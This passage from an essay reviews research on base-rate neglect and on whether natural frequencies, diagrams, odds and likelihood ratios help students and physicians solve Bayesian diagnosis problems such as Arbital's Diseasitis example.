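| Mammography | 7.8% | 80% | 89% |
| The 1978 problem, if the test misses no one | 2% | 100% | 95% |
| The guide's cancer | 1% | 99% | 99% |

Diseasitis distinguishes the inverse fallacy from ignoring the base rate better than any of the older problems do, and the guide's cancer problem can't separate the two. Eddy's physicians gave answers of about 75%, closer to what the inverse fallacy produces than to the 89% that comes from ignoring the base rate. For Diseasitis, an answer of 75% needs a follow-up question if the person has been using odds, because they may have calculated correctly and then misread 3 : 4 as 3/4.

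People may have answered 95% to the 1978 problem because they ignored the base rate, or because they did something much easier and subtracted the false-positive rate from 100%. Morgan and colleagues asked a second question that helps distinguish these explanations: how likely is a person with a *negative* result to have the disease? The test had a sensitivity of 100%, so no sick person could test negative, and the correct answer was zero whatever the base rate. The median answer was 5%, which base-rate neglect can't explain. Many of the practitioners had probably taken 95% to mean that any result, positive or negative, was 95% likely to be right.

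Yudkowsky expected something similar with the eggs. He thought people new to the problem would probably answer 30%, the share of pearl eggs that are blue, or 20%, which is 30% minus 10%. The same subtraction would give 60% for Diseasitis. Yudkowsky compares this to asking second-graders how old a bus driver is if eighteen people get on the bus and then seven more do, which many answer by adding the numbers to get 25.

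Some people make the opposite mistake of ignoring the test result and answering with the base rate alone, which would be 20% for Diseasitis. Johnson and Tubau note that researchers often find such answers, and that the typical errors depend on how the question is asked.

A problem can also be set so that people who neglect the base rate still answer correctly. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an experiment that applied the numbers from the guide's cancer problem to a genetic disorder and asked only whether the chance of having it was above or below 50%. Its companion question was about a test for high cholesterol that is right 95% of the time, given to obese patients of whom 80% have high cholesterol. A patient who tests positive is about 99% likely to have it. Someone who forgot the base rate would say 95% and still correctly choose "above 50%". Only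 the first question can reveal base-rate neglect, because its base rate and test result point to different answers.

### Was the neglect overstated?

In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996), Koehler argued that researchers had overstated how much people neglect base rates, and that outside the laboratory it is often unclear what the base rate is.

Galloway, a pathologist, gives an example of the second point. Suppose a pathologist looks at a slide and thinks it shows one tumour, but then a stain suggests another. The base rate that matters is how often each tumour occurs among patients whose slides look like this one. That depends on which patients the hospital receives and which slides the pathologist considers alike. Galloway says it is extremely rare to have a clear figure for this rate.

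Galloway also gave a problem of this kind, with numbers very close to Eddy's, to pathologists, other doctors and medical students in Britain. Before the stain, the patient has a 1% chance of having tumour B. The stain is positive for 80% of B tumours and 10% of A tumours, and this patient's stain is positive. The correct probability of tumour B is now 7.5%. The median answer in every group was 10%, far below Eddy's 75%. This result appears to support Koehler.

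The answers varied widely around the median, however. Among the consultant pathologists, 38% gave at least double the correct figure, 33% gave half of it or less, and some answers clustered between 90% and 100%. Only 43 of the 82 consultants who took the survey answered this question. If those who found it hardest skipped it, pathologists in general would do worse than these answers suggest.

Another objection is that these studies test the wrong skill. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* compares most of the experiments to algebra word problems, in which people receive all the numbers and must work out the equation. Johnson and Tubau report that some researchers, including Koehler, doubt whether such problems involve Bayesian reasoning at all, since the person answering may have no earlier belief to revise. A doctor who has seen hundreds of patients with a certain complaint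 does have an earlier belief, and may use it well without being able to do the calculation.

The 1978 problem partly answers Koehler's criticism. It states the base rate and tells people to assume they know nothing else about the patient, so ambiguity can't excuse an answer of 95%, which doctors were still giving four decades later. Base-rate neglect also occurs when the condition isn't very rare. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found it to varying degrees in many surgeons' responses to clinical scenarios. One scenario concerns a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a wrist bone, with a prior probability of 5%. A positive CT scan has a likelihood ratio of 3.4 : 1, only slightly stronger than the black strip, and raises the probability to only about 15%.

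Morgan and colleagues described realistic patients and left practitioners to supply the base rate themselves, and the results don't quite fit either side's argument. For a 45-year-old woman with no risk factors, the practitioners' median estimate of her chance of breast cancer before a mammogram was 5%, about twenty times too high. After a positive mammogram, their median estimate was 50%, while the evidence supports 3% to 9%.

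That second figure is close to what Bayes' rule gives from a starting estimate of 5%, so it need not reflect base-rate neglect. In the published evidence, the likelihood ratio for a positive mammogram is between 13 : 1 and 33 : 1. Multiplying odds of 1 : 19 by these ratios gives a probability between 41% and 63%. The researchers also calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each practitioner's two estimates, and the median was about 44 : 1. So the practitioners overrated the mammogram, but by far less than they had overrated the base rate. They made a different mistake with a negative result, after which their median estimate was still 5% when it should have been lower.

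Doctors elsewhere have overestimated the base rate by even more. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, the median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before testing was 10%, when the true figure was 0.2%.

The clearest case in the American survey was an older man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The median likelihood ratio that practitioners applied to a positive urine culture was 9 : 1, which is what the evidence supports. But they had first given him a 20% chance of a urinary tract infection, when the right figure was at most 1%. After the positive culture, their median estimate was 80%, and 71% of them would have prescribed antibiotics.

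## Evidence on whether these formats help people

According to a footnote on Arbital's counting page, people reason better about "20 out of 100 students" than about "20% of students". Yudkowsky made the same claim without a reference in an early draft of his waterfall page, and a commenter, Eric Rogstad, asked whether Arbital wanted "citation needed" norms. The claim is correct, but most people given counts still get these problems wrong. There is much less evidence on whether odds, which the guide teaches next, help people.

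### Counts against percentages

The best-known experiment is in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). Sixty students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule, worked through 15 problems, including the mammography one. They saw each problem twice, a week apart, once in percentages and once in natural frequencies, which are counts that preserve the base rate. Soares's count of the 100 students in the Diseasitis example uses natural frequencies.

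An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right figure, allowing for rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems when the numbers were given as percentages and 46% when they were given as counts. They did better with counts on all 15 problems. One problem, about a witness who says a taxi was blue, has an answer of 41%, close to the 43% for Diseasitis, so the benefit isn't confined to rare diseases.

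The working also shows that two mistakes became less common with counts. The inverse fallacy accounted for 67 of 433 answers with percentages and 36 of 445 with counts. The number of answers reached by subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate fell from 30 to 4.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer then gave four medical problems to 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, and published the results in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998). Each physician got two problems stated in percentages and two in counts. They solved 10% of the problems in percentages and 46% of those in counts.

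Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004) explain the scoring in a fuller account, *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*. They accepted an answer within five percentage points of the correct one if the physician's notes or a follow-up interview showed valid reasoning. Checking the reasoning was essential because a physician could ignore the test result, give the base rate, and still be within five points. In the bowel cancer problem, for example, the base rate was 0.3% and the correct answer was 4.8%.

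Some physicians ignored the base rate. When the problems used percentages, 18 of their 96 answers repeated the test's sensitivity and only one repeated the base rate. With counts, five repeated the sensitivity and 15 the base rate. For Diseasitis, the same shift would mean fewer people answering 90% and more answering 20%, which is closer to the correct answer. Among the physicians' answers that did not come from Bayesian reasoning, the average error was 29 percentage points with counts and 51 with percentages.

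The physicians noticed the difference themselves. A 59-year-old clinic director had calculated a 90% chance of breast cancer by adding the mammogram's 80% sensitivity to its 10% false-positive rate. When he reached a problem stated in counts, he said, "But that's so easy," and solved it.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the benefit but found lower scores. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that in the final version of that analysis, published in 2017, an average of 4% of answers were correct with percentages and 24% with counts.

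| Who answered | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students | 16% | 46% | 30 |
| German medical students and interns | 18% | 57% | 39 |
| German physicians | 10% | 46% | 36 |
| Average of the meta-analysis | 4% | 24% | 20 |

Counts therefore make correct answers about six times as common on average, but about three in four people still get the answer wrong. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a questionnaire study of 342 college students, found that counts helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. So a guide for people who find algebra hard can't rely on counts alone.

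### Turning counts back into percentages

Weber and colleagues investigated what the other three quarters were doing. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and one in counts, and asked them to write down their calculations. The count version asked for a "proportion" so that students could answer in either format.

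Of the students given counts, 49% converted them into percentages and calculated with those. Few went the other way. Only 18% of those given percentages turned them into counts, although the problem mentioned a sample of people they could have used. The share of correct answers depended mostly on which format they calculated with:

| | Calculated with counts | Calculated with percentages |
|---|---|---|
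| Problem given in counts | 61% correct | 9% correct |
| Problem given in percentages | 53% correct | 13% correct |

The students chose their own method, so those who used counts might simply have been better at mathematics. There is some evidence against this. Trainees for Germany's academic secondary schools got 50% of their answers correct, compared with 21% for the other students, but they were no more likely to use counts. Weber and colleagues attribute the use of probabilities to habit. German schools teach students to solve such problems with probabilities, and people who have practised a complicated method often keep using it when an easier one is available.

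This is encouraging for the guide. The Diseasitis problem gives percentages, like the problems in the bottom row, but Soares immediately tells readers to imagine 100 students. Four fifths of the Regensburg students did not take that step unprompted. But to show that the instruction raises scores from 13% to 53%, an experiment would have to assign people to use counts.

The choice of problem also mattered. When the numbers were given as counts, students solved 51% of the problems about heroin addiction but only 22% of those about drunk drivers. In the heroin problem, all 10 addicts had fresh needle marks. In the driving problem, 55 of the 100 drivers who caused accidents were drunk, as were 500 of the 9,900 who didn't. Diseasitis has its own story and round numbers, so it might not produce the average result.

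### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give two reasons. The first is that the arithmetic is easier. Someone with counts for Diseasitis only has to work out 18/(18 + 24), while someone with percentages has to multiply each rate by the size of its group before adding.

Their second reason is that people and other animals evolved to learn about the world one case at a time, long before anyone invented percentages, so the mind should handle tallies better. They imagine an old physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people. Ten had a certain disease, and eight of those ten had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, the physician needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to see that about 8 in 103 such patients have the disease. The physician can ignore the base rate because the counts already reflect it.

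Leda Cosmides and John Tooby also argued that people are good intuitive statisticians when given frequencies. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer report that when Cosmides and Tooby restated the 1978 Harvard problem in counts, 76% of answers were correct. This was an easy case because Cosmides and Tooby assumed that the test detected every sick person.

Steven Sloman and Aron Barbey defend the rival explanation, known as the nested-sets account, that counts make it easier to see one group inside another. The 18 sick students with black results are part of the 42 students with black results, who are part of the class of 100. This account doesn't require an inherited skill with frequencies, and it implies that other ways of making the groups clear would help too.

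The two accounts are hard to separate because natural frequencies fit both. Suppose the nurse said that 90 out of 100 sick students and 30 out of 100 healthy students get a black result. These are counts, but from two separate groups of 100. Meeting students as they came wouldn't produce counts in this form, and the two groups don't fit inside one class. Both accounts therefore predict that this version would be no easier than percentages.

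A simplified version of the problems shows that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. Some students were told only how likely a person was to have both the condition and a positive result, and how likely a positive result was overall. For Diseasitis these would be 18% and 42%, and students would only have to divide the first by the second. The Salzburg students solved 28% of these problems in percentages and 50% in counts, although the arithmetic was about equally easy. The medical students solved 50% and 68%. Supporters of the nested-sets explanation could still reply that two percentages about one person don't prompt anyone to picture a group.

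Evidence about who benefits leans towards the nested-sets account. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, reasoned that an evolved skill with frequencies should work automatically, while seeing how the groups fit together should take deliberate thought. They found that differences in how people think predicted how well they reasoned, which fits the nested-sets account better. Chapman and Liu's finding about numeracy also fits it better. Neither finding is decisive, because even someone with a natural feel for frequencies has to understand a written problem and do a division.

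McDowell and Jacobs found that counts had a smaller advantage over percentages when both versions came with a visual aid. If a picture gives some of the same help as counts, whole numbers can't be the only thing that helps.

The guide's own pictures fit the nested-sets account better. The frequency diagram contains counts, but it shows the whole class at once, with the sick students as one part of it, so readers don't have to tally cases over time. The square shows areas instead of people, and the waterfall shows water, which can't be counted, but a reader can still see that the red water is part of the pool. If these formats helped only because the mind is suited to counting, the square and the waterfall should help very little.

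Weber and colleagues cite studies in which tree diagrams, grids of small figures and squares like Arbital's improved people's answers, along with one exception. A later literature review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, describes the results as mixed and affected by other features of the problem. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021) gave 111 medical students four problems either as text or as a tree, and measured both speed and accuracy. They concluded that trees with counts made the students more efficient. There seems to be no comparable test of the waterfall.

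The wording of the question may also matter. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* offers a third explanation, based on how many steps a problem takes and whether the question matches the form of the numbers. By that standard, Diseasitis is a mismatch for a reader who solves it by counting, because it asks for a probability. Soares's bag of students helps that reader get from counts to a probability.

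### Teaching people to make their own counts

Most of these experiments gave people counts without training them. The guide gives readers percentages and teaches them to turn these into counts, so experiments on training are closer to what it does.

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a computer tutorial by Peter Sedlmeier that taught people to convert percentages into counts using tree diagrams and grids. A second group learned to put the percentages into the formula for Bayes' rule. Training in counts had about twice the immediate effect of training in the formula, and the gap widened over time. Five weeks later, the median score was 90% correct for people trained in counts and 15% for those trained in the formula.

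Stephanie Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage found a similar result when they tested a classroom version with medical students. Two months after the lesson, they gave the students a new problem stated in percentages. Both kinds of training helped, but almost three times as many students benefited from learning to use counts as from learning the formula.

These are the strongest results in the guide's favour, because people had to solve problems in percentages after the lesson. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also found that just having heard of Bayes' rule made almost no difference. Medical students who knew of it solved 49% of their problems, compared with 47% for those who didn't. Some wrote that the rule would give the answer but that they had forgotten it.

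The tutorials don't show whether readers should go on to the guide's second method, the odds form, because the formula in them uses percentages. That formula takes three multiplications and a division, and the odds form is much shorter.

### Giving doctors a likelihood ratio

Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues ran the largest relevant trial, reported in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (2015). They asked 874 doctors, nearly all in Britain, for the probability that a patient had an invented illness called Green syndrome. The patient had a 50% chance of having it before testing positive on a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

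In odds this is about as easy as a problem can be. The prior odds are 1 : 1 and the likelihood ratio is 6 : 1, so the posterior odds are 6 : 1 and the probability is 6/7, or 86%. All the doctors read a short text that included the likelihood ratio of 6. The researchers randomly assigned them to get the text alone or with one of three aids:

| What the doctors got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% |
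| Text and a nomogram | 25.8% |
| Text and a tree showing 1,000 patients | 35.3% |
| Text and a plot of probability before and after the test | 39.9% |

A nomogram is a chart with three scales. The doctor lays a straight line from the starting probability through the likelihood ratio and reads the answer off the third scale, without having to multiply or convert between probability and odds. The nomogram doubled the share of correct answers but did worse than the tree. The plot, which also let doctors read off the answer, did slightly better than the tree, although it contained no counts.

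Base-rate neglect can't explain these failures, because at a starting probability of 50%, someone who ignores the base rate and uses only the likelihood ratio still gets the right answer. Most of the doctors who had only the text didn't know how to use a likelihood ratio of 6.

Those who had the tree made a different mistake. Many could find the number of sick patients with positive results but did not divide it by the right total. When the researchers asked how many patients with a positive result had Green syndrome, 84% correctly answered 300, but only 35% gave the right probability, which is 300 divided by the 350 patients with positive results.

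This trial tested whether a likelihood ratio helps doctors who may never have learned to use one. It is weak evidence against the guide, which explains what the ratio means and how to multiply by it, and stronger evidence against printing a likelihood ratio in a journal without explaining how to use it.

Plainer wording may help. In *Communicating accuracy of tests to general practitioners*, Steurer, Fischer and colleagues gave a clinical case to 263 general practitioners at Swiss conferences. Some learned only that the test was positive, some also learned its sensitivity and specificity, and some instead learned its likelihood ratio in everyday language. The everyday wording improved their estimates.

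Everyday language can also lead to a mistake. A reader who hears that a positive result is twice as likely in sick people may double the probability of sickness instead of the odds. In one group, 25 of 79 general practitioners made this mistake. The error is small when the disease is unlikely, since a ratio of 2 : 1 should raise 10% to 18% and doubling gives 20%. It is larger with Diseasitis, where tripling 20% gives 60% instead of the correct 43%. At a base rate of 40%, tripling would give an impossible probability of 120%.

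*Simplifying likelihood ratios* (2002) calls likelihood ratios one of the best measures of a test's accuracy, but says that doctors seldom use them because converting between odds and probability requires a calculator. The article proposes a bedside method that avoids odds.

Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, argue that people naturally combine information by adding, when the laws of probability often require multiplying. Biases shrank when the researchers expressed problems in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For Diseasitis, one could score every doubling of the odds as one point. Prior odds of 1 : 4 are then −2, a black result adds about 1.6, and the total of −0.4 corresponds to odds of about 3 : 4. The reader would still have to convert those odds to a probability of 3/7.

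No published experiment seems to have compared people taught the odds form with people taught counting. Until one does, the argument for teaching odds is that the calculation is short.

### What readers of the Diseasitis pages reported

Nobody seems to have run a trial of the Diseasitis pages themselves. Readers' comments are a poor substitute, because few readers comment and those who gave up on the pages had little reason to. The comments are useful mainly for deciding what a trial should test.

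Readers most obviously had trouble turning odds of 3 : 4 into a probability of 3/7. Gränert worked it out, but yassine chaouche called the step unclear, and kai weynberg couldn't follow the same conversion in the widget problem. Two other readers of Yudkowsky's page mistook the odds for a share of the total and thought they had found an error. Sam smith wanted to change 18 : 24 to 18 : 42, and Anareth A pointed out that 18/24 is 3/4, not 3/7. The doctors in Ben-Shlomo and colleagues' study had trouble with the total even when looking at a tree diagram showing whole numbers of patients, so odds may not be the only cause.

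On Arbital's counting page, chaouche asked whether the nurse's question was the same as asking how often the test is correct. Rivera had seen the same confusion in other people. The question is reasonable, since news reports and packaging often give a single accuracy figure for a test, while the strip has two.

Adam Zerner would have preferred a real illness such as strep throat. The evidence slightly favours the guide's invented disease. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues invented Green syndrome so that doctors' knowledge of a real disease would not affect their answers. A reader who has had strep throat may have views about how common it is in people with sore throats, but has to accept 20% to solve the problem.

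An editors' note on Yudkowsky's page about eliminating possibilities records a request for a different problem, because Diseasitis "was getting repetitive". Repeating one example lets readers compare methods without learning a new story each time. But by the third page a reader can recognise the answer, 3/7, without being able to calculate it, and only a new problem would show whether they know the method.
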